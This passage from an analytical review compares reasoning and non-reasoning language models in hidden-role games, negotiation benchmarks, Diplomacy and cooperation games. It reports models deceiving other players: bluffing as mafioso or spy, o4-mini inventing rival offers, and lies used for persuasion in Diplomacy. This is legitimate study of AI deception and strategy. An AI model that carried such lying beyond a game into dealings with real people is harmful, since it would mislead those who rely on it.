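| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 23 | 56 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini were about equally good at lying, but Grok was 30 points better at detecting lies. A villager who votes at random wins about half the time, and Claude did barely better than that. In one game, the detective named the mafioso in her first message. Claude replied that it was leaning towards believing her, but then voted against her.

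Disclosing looks like the easiest of the three skills, since it mostly requires speaking up. As detective, GPT-5 mini accused the mafioso in the first round of 99.8% of its games. In 69.9% of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, which largely explains its low score.

It is unclear whether reasoning explains Grok's success. Grok 3 Mini is a reasoning model and GPT-5 mini played with minimal reasoning effort, but different companies also trained the two models on different data, so the cause could be something else.

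The results also depended on how the game was presented. Speaking last raised the detective's win rate by 7.1 percentage points, more than the gap between many of the models. Replacing about 800 words of instructions with 12 produced deception scores that correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5.

Advice in the prompt can also change the results. He and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read ten of its own Werewolf games and write a strategy guide. With the guide in the prompt, its werewolves won 67% of their games against a copy without it, up from 37%. The same method made little difference in two other hidden-role games. A model's score at lying may therefore be well below what it could achieve with better instructions.

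He and colleagues also rated models separately on each side of six hidden-role games. One is Resistance, in which two of the five players are secretly spies. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and the spies try to get onto the team to sabotage it. GPT-5 mini had an Elo rating of 1296 on the Resistance side, the highest of any model, but only 1076 as a spy. Much of its strength came from keeping spies off the teams it proposed, 43% of which included a spy, compared with 79% of randomly chosen teams. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B rated higher as a spy (1050) than on the Resistance side (603).

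These gaps need to be compared with a baseline, since some games favour one side even when everybody plays at random. Resistance is balanced under random play, so the gaps there reflect how the models play. In another game, Chameleon, random play gives the lone deceiver an advantage of 200 Elo points. The models did better on average as the deceiver even after this advantage is subtracted.

In Chameleon, detecting a liar can also conflict with keeping a secret. Four players know a secret word, and the fifth, the Chameleon, has to pretend to know it. Everybody gives a clue, and then the group discusses who is lying. In one game, copies of GPT-5 mini gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", which were suitably indirect. During the discussion, one of them explained that all four pointed to rugby.

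GPT-5 mini never gave the secret word as its clue, but named it in the discussion in 70% of its games. GPT-4o did so in 96%. This mistake helps the Chameleon, who gets a chance to guess the word if caught. The Chameleon guessed correctly in 63% of games when somebody had said the word, but only 15% when nobody had. The prompt never warned the players that the Chameleon could read their messages, so some of these leaks may come from unclear instructions. Still, a player with a good grasp of what others know should have noticed that the Chameleon was taking part in the discussion.

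### Do better reasoners win more often?

He and colleagues tested ten models, from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5 mini, on 22 games, including Resistance and Chameleon. They compared the models' game ratings with their scores on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both reward step-by-step problem solving, though neither is purely a mathematics test.

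Models with high benchmark scores also tended to do well in hidden-role games. Hidden-role ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro scores and 0.76 with GPQA scores. The correlations were slightly higher for the theory-of-mind tests, ToMBench (0.90) and FANToM (0.87).

By contrast, performance in economic games, which involved bargaining and trading, had almost no correlation with MMLU-Pro, GPQA or ToMBench (−0.09 to 0.05), though its correlation with FANToM was 0.41. Correlations for simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors fell in between, from 0.38 to 0.58.

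All four hidden-role correlations are significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.65 when there are ten pairs of scores. But with only ten models, they are still imprecise. The plausible range is roughly 0.6 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and 0.4 to 0.95 for the one of 0.81. These ranges overlap too much to conclude that theory of mind predicts success better than general reasoning does.

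A correlation across models does not show that skills transfer from one task to the other. Larger models usually do better at both science questions and Werewolf, which would produce a strong correlation even if training on mathematics did nothing for their play.

The weak results for economic games are also hard to interpret. They rest on only two games, and the ratings clearly separate only GPT-5 mini from the other nine models, with no separation among those nine, so there is little ranking for the benchmarks to predict.

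The scoring may also penalise sensible behaviour. In the bargaining game, two players divide ten tokens, and if they fail to agree, neither gets anything. The player with more tokens wins, so accepting four tokens can lose the game, while rejecting them leaves the scores level. GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Someone who simply wanted as many tokens as possible might well prefer GPT-5 mini as their negotiator.

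He and colleagues suspect that today's training improves general reasoning and theory of mind, both useful in hidden-role games, more than it improves strategy in economic, bluffing and simple matrix games. They did not train any of the models or compare them before and after training, so this remains a hypothesis, and their ratings give some reason to doubt it. GPT-5 mini, the only model in the group that reasoned at length, came first in all five families of games, but it led the second-placed model by 147 Elo points in economic games and by only 24 in hidden-role games. One model is not enough to settle the question, but if reasoning training explains GPT-5 mini's success, the benefit doesn't seem to be concentrated in hidden-role games.

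The detailed voting results also give little evidence that long reasoning improves detection. As villagers in Werewolf, GPT-5 mini cast 77% of its votes for a werewolf and the non-reasoning GPT-4o cast 76%. Random voting would have given about 40%, and Qwen3-1.7B reached only 16%.

### Reasoning models in Avalon

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of reasoning models. The test uses Avalon, a relative of Resistance, with four good players and two evil ones. The players choose a party for each of up to five quests, and a single evil member can make the quest fail. The good team wins by completing three quests. The researchers removed the game's special roles to focus on detecting deception.

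Some of this detection requires only logic. Suppose two of five players are evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one of the two evil players, so the fifth player, Eve, must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters failed this puzzle. Larger models could solve it, but had more trouble in long games with real conversation.

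In the main experiment, each team consisted of copies of one player. The researchers compared R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both reasoning models, with ReCon, a method that guides the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 through several prompts on each turn. They also tested their own system, GRAIL. The table shows the good team's wins out of 20 games:

| Good team | Against random play | Against ReCon | Against R1 | Against o4-mini |
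|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| ReCon | 16 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| GRAIL | 19 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

R1 won 57 of its 80 games on the good side, far more than ReCon, which won 34. But o4-mini won only 30, so being a reasoning model was not enough to detect deception well.

In the same results, ReCon, the prompted GPT-4.1, won 60 of its 80 games as evil, compared with 37 for R1 and 29 for o4-mini. It was better than R1 at deceiving, though R1 was better at detecting deception. Prompting may again be the reason, because ReCon had extra guidance that the reasoning models lacked.

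In GRAIL, GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and writes the messages, while a separate statistical model, trained on records of more than 100,000 games, estimates how likely each player is to be evil. The system won 60 of its 80 games with less than a tenth of the output tokens that the others used, and it won 67% of its games in a study with human players. In Avalon, where votes and failed quests leave a reliable record, much of detecting deception is evidently calculation. Training on mathematics seems most likely to help with this part of the game.

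It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code helps in these games, because none of the four studies compares a reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart. R1's results would be much more informative if DeepSeek-V3 had played the same games with the same prompts, although R1's extra training in role-play and conversation could still explain some of any difference.

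## Negotiating and forming alliances

Unlike in poker or Werewolf, both sides in a negotiation can gain, but only if each works out what the other wants.

### Claiming value and creating it

A negotiator's reservation price is the price at which a deal is worth the same to them as walking away. If the buyer's is $50 and the seller's is $30, the $20 difference is the bargaining surplus. Haggling over a single price only divides the surplus, which is called claiming value. When the parties negotiate over more than one issue, they can also create value by making the surplus larger.

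Suppose a job candidate and an employer have agreed on a salary but not on the vacation allowance or start date. The candidate wants up to 10 extra vacation days and a start date up to 10 weeks later. Each extra vacation day is worth $100 to the candidate and costs the employer $300. Each week of delay is worth $300 to the candidate and costs the employer $100. Without any extra vacation or delay, the job would be worth $1,000 less to the candidate than their best alternative, and the employer would be $3,000 better off than with its next-best applicant.

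| Deal | Candidate's surplus | Employer's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each issue (5 days, 5 weeks) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Trade across issues (0 days, 10 weeks) | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Candidate holds out (5 days, 10 weeks) | $2,500 | $500 | $3,000 |

Splitting each issue down the middle wastes half the available value, even though it looks fair. In the third deal, the candidate gets more, but the total for both sides is smaller. To find the trade, each side has to learn which issue matters more to the other. A candidate who admits they don't care about vacation makes the trade possible but gives up a bargaining chip.

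### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on cases adapted from a negotiation course at an American business school. Each side had private information about its own preferences, and the sides exchanged messages for up to six rounds.

The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13. One entry test was a house sale in which no deal was possible, because the buyer planned to redevelop the site commercially and the seller would accept only residential use. Of the 232 models that responded reliably, 83 failed to walk away every time in six attempts.

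The human results come from three other cases:

| Case | Who negotiated | Deals analyzed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a small property | GPT-5 and a student | 68 | GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus |
| Executive job offer, seven issues | GPT-5 with a planning aid and a student | 40 | The student took 53.8% of the surplus |
| Consulting job offer, six issues | Two students | 23 | 87.4% of the maximum surplus created |
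| Consulting job offer, six issues | Two copies of GPT-5 | 19 | 96.0% of the maximum surplus created |

With the planning aid, the model wrote private notes before each message, covering the offers so far and the other side's priorities, followed by a plan. GPT-5 also used the aid in half of the property negotiations. It took 62.4% of the surplus with the aid and 58.1% without it, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

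Zhu and colleagues describe these results as evidence of "AGI-level performance", but the data don't support a claim that strong. GPT-5 always played the buyer in the property case, and no two students negotiated that case with each other, so some of GPT-5's lead could come from the buyer having the easier role. In the executive case, the students' average share has a 95% confidence interval from 44.5% to 62.9%, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable advantage for the students. Most of the students were also inexperienced negotiators. In the property case, 31 of the 46 who described their experience had negotiated only a few times.

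The consulting case is the best evidence that GPT-5 can create value. But two copies of a model share the same tendencies, which may make it easier for each to predict the other's priorities.

### Good arithmetic, poor deals

Zhu and colleagues do not compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, but their results allow a rough comparison. The table shows how much of the possible surplus each model created with a copy of itself in the consulting case, what share it claimed against other models, and how often it correctly calculated its own payoff from a multi-issue deal. All figures are percentages, without the planning aid:

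| Model | Created with a copy | Claimed, several issues | Claimed, price only | Own payoff correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 55.7 | 63.1 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 94.6 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 46.2 | 52.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 58.9 | 44.7 | 83.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 78.0 | 36.5 | 51.3 | 95.8 |

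The reasoning model o4-mini almost always correctly calculated what a deal was worth to it, while the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 almost never did. But o4-mini claimed 10 points less of the surplus than GPT-4.1 in multi-issue cases and did no better on price. Any skill at calculation that o4-mini gained from training on mathematics was not enough to make it a good negotiator. However, o4-mini is probably a much smaller model than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5, which also reasons, did far better than both.

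Creating value and claiming it are also fairly separate skills. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed the largest share of the value in multi-issue cases, but when negotiating with a copy of itself it created much less value than pairs of students did.

The planning aid raised the surplus that GPT-4.1 created when negotiating with a copy of itself from 80.5% to 89.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 80.0% to 90.3%. GPT-5 barely changed. With the aid, no model did significantly worse than the students. As with false-belief questions, a prompt to keep track of the other side brought ordinary models closer to what the best ones managed unaided. But o4-mini's share in multi-issue cases against other models fell from 36.5% to 30.6% with the aid.

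Another language model read the transcripts and counted lies, such as invented rival offers. o4-mini told about 6 lies per 100 messages in multi-issue cases and 47 when only the price was at stake, perhaps because claims about costs or urgency are hard to check. In the multi-issue cases, lying correlated with slightly better results. A negotiator who told one more lie per message than the other side could expect about 3 more points of the surplus.

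### Closing the deal at the worst price

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) reports much worse results in a setting closer to everyday use, where an AI agent buys a product or arranges a meeting for a user. The main score, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent gets for its user. If the user would pay at most $50 and the seller would accept no less than $30, buying at $49 would score 0.05.

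The agents ran on GPT-4.1 with a chain of thought, and on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at high reasoning settings. They closed nearly every purchase, but all four models scored at or near zero, meaning they usually paid almost the highest price their user would accept.

To separate skill from luck, Microsoft Research also compared each agent's moves with those of a simple program that gathers information, opens with a favorable offer and concedes only when better options run out. In 95% of purchases, GPT-4.1 neither followed this procedure well nor got a good price. The three reasoning models mostly followed it, but still got poor prices in roughly 90% of purchases. GPT-4.1 is also an older model, so reasoning training is only one possible reason the other models followed the procedure better.

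The models did better at scheduling, where the two sides had opposite preferences over time slots. In more than half of its tasks, each model followed a good procedure and secured at least half of the available value. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%. Microsoft also reports in its post that agents settled below the midpoint on average, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless the two results come from different prompts.

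### Why the two studies disagree

The two price negotiations differed in several ways:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Microsoft Research |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GPT-5 | Four other models |
| Seller | Students | Gemini 3 Flash |
| First offer | Either side, at random | Always the seller, above the buyer's limit |
| Maximum rounds | 6 | 10 |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 60% | Near zero |

Both studies measure the buyer's share on the same scale, so the scoring doesn't explain their different results. One study compares GPT-5 with students and the other compares agents with the best possible deal, but a share near zero is poor by either standard, since even the losing students kept 40%.

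In some of Microsoft's negotiations, Gemini 3 Flash played both sides. It took nearly all the surplus as the seller and got almost none as the buyer, even though its reasoning setting was higher as the buyer. Because the same model played both sides, either the rules favor the seller or the model sells far more stubbornly than it buys. The opening offer is one obvious possible cause. A seller who starts above the buyer's limit can make any price just below that limit look like a concession, and a buyer that treats staying within its budget as success will accept it.

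The instructions also mattered. The basic prompt described only the agent's role and tools. When the researchers told agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome, GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. GPT-5.4 could evidently bargain harder than it did with the basic prompt, though it still fell far short of an even split. Researchers have also trained small models to negotiate better, so language models don't inevitably accept poor prices.

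Results for GPT-4.1, the only model in both studies, also suggest that the setup matters. In *PieArena*, the model got 52% of the surplus when haggling over price with other models, playing buyer and seller equally often, but it got almost nothing as a buyer in Microsoft's marketplace.

GPT-5, which Microsoft did not test, may be unusually good at haggling. It did much better on price than every other model Zhu and colleagues tested, including the newer GPT-5.2. Finding out how much of the conflict between the results comes from the opponents would require testing GPT-5 in Microsoft's marketplace or GPT-5.4 against the students.

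### What more thinking changes

A thinking switch would show whether a chain of thought helps a model bargain. The closest available test varies the amount of thinking instead of turning it off. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 720 supply-chain negotiations with GPT-5.2 at three effort settings:

| Reasoning effort | Average rounds | Efficiency after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 70.7% |
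| Medium | 2.68 | 76.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 78.5% |

With more thinking, the agents agreed sooner and so lost less value to delay. Every negotiation ended in a deal at all three settings, and the value of the deals before counting delay did not change significantly. The buyer's share did not change significantly either, but this is only weak evidence that the agents got no better at claiming value, because if both sides thought harder, their gains would cancel out.

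The opening offer seems to matter more than the amount of thinking. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compares ordinary thinking with a method called TMI, using Qwen and DeepSeek models as buyers. On a $1,000 item, the TMI buyers opened about $37 lower than the buyers using ordinary thinking, raised their offers by $18 more, and finished about $20 lower. The models considered their room to bargain under both methods but chose different opening prices. Because both methods involve thinking, the result shows that the content of the thinking matters, but it does not show whether reasoning training helps.

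Comparisons between models suggest a similar pattern. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the reasoning model o3 opened aggressively and then conceded enough to make a deal, so it often reached agreement and got a large share of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash settled quickly and got less.

But o4-mini showed no such consistent style in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025). As a buyer, it opened at about $225,000, much like the non-reasoning GPT-4.1-mini. It sometimes made much larger concessions than the other models, even when it had the stronger position. As a seller, it hardly conceded at all when its position was weak, while GPT-4.1-mini was steadier. Changing tactics to suit the situation may be reasonable, but there is usually little reason to make large concessions from a strong position.

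There is little evidence on whether reasoning makes models better at keeping secrets, but one example from Zhu and colleagues shows that a plan can cause a leak. An agent playing the recruiter, with the planning aid, offered a salary of $148,000, then added that its ceiling for the day was $150,000 and asked which number the candidate could accept. This gave the candidate no reason to accept the lower offer. The agent had already written the disclosure into its private plan.

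*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies honesty between bargainers who have private reservation prices, but its choice of models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning models come from OpenAI and Alibaba, while the non-reasoning ones are Claude models. The OpenAI models also had only 2,048 tokens for their thinking and answer combined, while Alibaba's had up to 81,920. The researchers left the Claude models' thinking mode off to save money. Running those models with thinking both on and off would have allowed a comparison within the same model.

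### Alliances in Diplomacy

Forming an alliance adds the problem of deciding whom to trust. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each move, often in private, then all submit their orders at once, and their promises are not binding. A player usually needs allies to gain centers, but wins outright only by taking 18, some of which may belong to those allies.

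Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a system that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score adds up the last year the player survived, the number of centers it held and, for a win, the number of years left, so each extra center is worth one point.

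OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, a non-reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were the two best players. The researchers also ran the two models without any messages between players:

| Version of the game | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | +3.1 | 0.021 |
| With messages | +0.65 | 0.79 |

The evidence that messages reduced o3's lead is weak, and so is the evidence that reasoning improved its planning more than its diplomacy. Based on the p-values, o3's leads with and without messages differ by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

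Even if the drop is real, it does not show that o3 was bad at talking to other players. They stayed on unusually good terms with it as its army grew, but were much less friendly to Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these good relations held o3 back because it tended to avoid taking territory from its allies. If so, o3 was good at forming alliances, and its failure to exploit them reflected an inclination rather than a lack of skill, as a refusal to cooperate in a social dilemma can.

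The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training. A better test would compare models built on the same base, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, with and without messages, over many more than 20 games of each kind. Stronger opponents would also help, since a model may need little diplomatic skill to do well against six copies of Devstral-Small.

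Another of their experiments tests persuasion more directly. Turkey starts with every other power as an enemy and has one round of negotiation to improve relations. The most persuasive models were DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with ordinary persuasion. This weakens the idea that reasoning helps only with planning, although GPT-4.1-mini's small size may also explain its poor result. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but Mistral-Small played all the powers Turkey tried to persuade, and other models may respond differently.

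Changes to the prompt also had large effects in this game. Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time. After the researchers told it to attack, in increasingly forceful language, the rate fell to 24.1%. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Much of these models' apparent weakness at strategy may therefore come from a tendency to play cautiously by default.

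### How models talk to their allies

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in players' messages to each other from about 4,000 games between people. The tactics included discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and sharing information about other players.

All eight tactics were more common among players who then gained supply centers. Discussing moves correlated most strongly with gains (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20), while explaining one's reasoning was lower (0.18). These correlations are modest and may not be causal. A player in a strong position has more to offer and so may write more, and longer messages contain more of every tactic.

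The researchers then took 1,000 moments from these games and had three models write the next message in place of a human player. They measured how far each model's mix of tactics was from the human mix. A version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs was much further from the human mix than the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the largest gaps in discussing moves and sharing information. Li and colleagues suggest that the focus on mathematics and code limited the model's ability to negotiate like a person.

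Their own results give a reason to doubt this explanation. The model closest to the human mix was Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral. Its larger size may have helped, but its result shows that reasoning training does not have to produce an unusual style. The Llama model was trained to imitate R1's answers, and Huan and colleagues found that this kind of training, unlike reinforcement learning, seriously damaged skills outside mathematics. The Llama result may therefore be a side effect of imitation.

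Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players moved all three models closer to the human mix, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. None of the models played a full game after this training, so it is unknown whether writing more like successful human players would have won them more territory.

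## Strategic calculation and willingness to cooperate

In Diplomacy, o3 seemed to avoid attacking its allies even when attacking would have helped it win. Simple games with known payoffs make it easier to distinguish such an inclination from a lack of skill, because researchers can measure both whether a model finds the best reply to the other players' moves and whether it chooses to cooperate.

### When keeping the tokens pays

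In a smaller public goods game, four players each have 10 tokens to keep or contribute. The pool doubles, and all four share it equally.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Keeping the tokens always yields 5 more than contributing them, so it is the right choice in a single round for a player whose only goal is a higher total of their own. A model that contributes has either miscalculated or acted on some other goal.

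Now suppose the game lasts ten rounds, and the other three contribute until somebody keeps their tokens, after which they never contribute again. A player who always contributes earns 200. One who keeps everything from the start earns 25 in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, or 115 in total. If the length is uncertain and another round follows with probability p, contributing is at least as good when:

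20 / (1 − p) ≥ 25 + 10p / (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is at least one third. But if the other three would contribute no matter what, keeping everything is best and would earn 250 over ten rounds. Keeping everything is also best if they never contribute, or if everybody knows that the current round is the last. The right choice depends on how the others will react, so a cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether a model played well.

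### Finding the best reply

Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tried to measure calculation directly by testing 22 models on 13 games. Their method assumes that players think to different depths. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player replies to a level-0 player, and each higher level replies to a mixture of the levels below it. The researchers had each model play each game 30 times, then estimated the average depth that best explained its choices, allowing for some noise. Here are the estimates for five models:

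| Model | Competitive | Coordination | Prisoner's dilemma | Sequential | Unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 | 4.23 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 4.23 |

Across the 13 games, R1 scored higher than V3 in ten and o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4o in nine. o3-mini had the highest score in seven, sometimes tied with other models. Jia and colleagues also read the reasoning of the three leading models and found that longer chains did not consistently lead to better decisions. Results depended more on the style of reasoning, such as guarding against the worst case or predicting the opponent's move.

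The scores for the competitive games are easier to interpret than those for other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. A level-1 player therefore defects, as do players at every higher level. The formula never predicts cooperation more than half the time, so a model that nearly always cooperates will look like a shallow or erratic thinker. o1-preview's score of 0.14 may reflect a willingness to cooperate.

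The coordination game has a similar problem. The risky option yields 8 if both players choose it and 0 if only one does. The safe option yields 7 if the other player takes the risk and 5 if both play safe. Against a random opponent, the safe option averages 6 and the risky one 4, so players at every level above zero choose the safe one. R1's high score suggests that it usually played safe, which would earn two copies 5 each when they could have had 8. Jia and colleagues suggest that R1 did well here because its training optimized it for social interaction and mutual benefit, but this is a guess, and it fits poorly with a score that rewards playing safe.

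In Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a larger set of games separates calculation from cooperation more clearly. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games:

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Competitiveness | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation rate | 1.5% | 71.5% |

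The models clearly differed much more in how often they cooperated than in their scores for strategic depth, although "converge" overstates how similar those scores were. A model's developer was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four leading models all cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%, so reasoning made little difference there.

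Cooperation also changed in opposite directions at the two companies over time. It fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies moved towards reasoning models over this period, which suggests that reasoning training does not always reduce cooperation. Even within OpenAI's range, the much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

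The last round of a ten-round game is informative because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth, but never in the tenth. It evidently took into account that cooperating in the last round could bring no later benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds. Affonso thinks it may value cooperation for its own sake, but could not rule out that it did not reason backwards from the end of the game.

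Willingness to cooperate also had little to do with conceding too readily in bargaining. Models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when dividing a sum of money.

### Cooperation with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, reported large drops in cooperation when they compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Each model played single rounds of several games, 100 times per game. Their public goods game has the same structure as the four-player example above. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated:

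| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 96 | 93 |

Results differ greatly within the OpenAI and Google pairs but barely change within the Claude pair. The Claude comparison is also the only one that clearly uses the same weights, because it tests one model with thinking on and off. In the DeepSeek pair, V3 cooperated so rarely in the prisoner's dilemma that R1 had almost no room to cooperate less.

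Li and Shirado also sharply reduced GPT-4o's cooperation without further training, by having it break the public goods decision into steps and work through them before choosing. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 0.96 to 0.33. Asking it to reconsider its first decision cut cooperation by 58%. Part of the difference between GPT-4o and o1 may therefore come from writing more before choosing, so the difference does not show that training on mathematics and code made o1 more selfish.

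The content of the steps may matter as well as their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last of five was to consider uncertainty and protect its own interests. A plan like that should reduce cooperation, but we can't infer from this what a more neutral plan would do.

In another experiment, groups of four played ten rounds. Cooperation stayed close to 100% in all-GPT-4o groups, which earned an average of 3,932 points, and near 20% in all-o1 groups, which earned 740. Full cooperation only doubles what a group starts with, so the fivefold gap in earnings should not be possible if the totals included tokens that players kept. The totals therefore appear to count only the gains from contributing. If so, the gap in earnings is another measure of the gap in cooperation.

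In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less over time, while o1 contributed more than it had at the start. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. It's hard to call o1's behavior bad planning, because Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain.

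### More thinking, more contributions, less money

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that reasoning models contributed less in their seven-player, 15-round game. In the pool that allowed sanctions, a player could spend one token to reward another player with one token or punish them by taking away three. The researchers counted a player as a free rider if it contributed at most 5 of its 20 tokens.

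| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

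Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. But more reasoning doesn't always make a model less cooperative. Within o3-mini, the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, contributions were higher when reasoning effort was higher.

o3-mini's payoff fell as its contributions rose. If everybody keeps everything, each player ends the round with 40 tokens, including 20 for rewards and punishments. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the average payoff, so the high-effort players' contributions of 12.6 should have raised it to about 47.5, but they averaged only 37.0. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishment probably destroyed most of the missing 10.6. These players were willing to pay for the group's benefit, but they spent so much on punishment that they ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

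A model's willingness to cooperate can differ greatly from one game to another. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens in this game but cooperated only 3 times out of 100 in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma.

### Calculating one round at a time

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examined how small open models respond to different opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some opponents used a generous strategy that sustains cooperation, and others an extortionate one that exploits it. Ideally, a model should cooperate much more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The difference in cooperation rates was +0.53 for Qwen3-8B, +0.33 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and +0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. The two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B, averaged −0.03, and Llama cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

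On average, the reasoning models were better at adjusting to their partners. They also cooperated more in single rounds with strangers whose reputation they didn't know (60% against 20%), the opposite of what Li and Shirado found. Because the two groups come from different model families, neither result isolates the effect of reasoning.

The reasoning models often made a specific mistake in repeated games, which Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows clearly. It let p be the chance that the opponent cooperates, then calculated:

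expected payoff from cooperating = 3p

expected payoff from defecting = 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

The model defected because the expected payoff from defecting, 4p + 1, is always greater than the expected payoff from cooperating, 3p, where p is the probability that the opponent cooperates. The algebra is correct for one round, but the game had 30 rounds, and defecting in one could change what the opponent did in the next.

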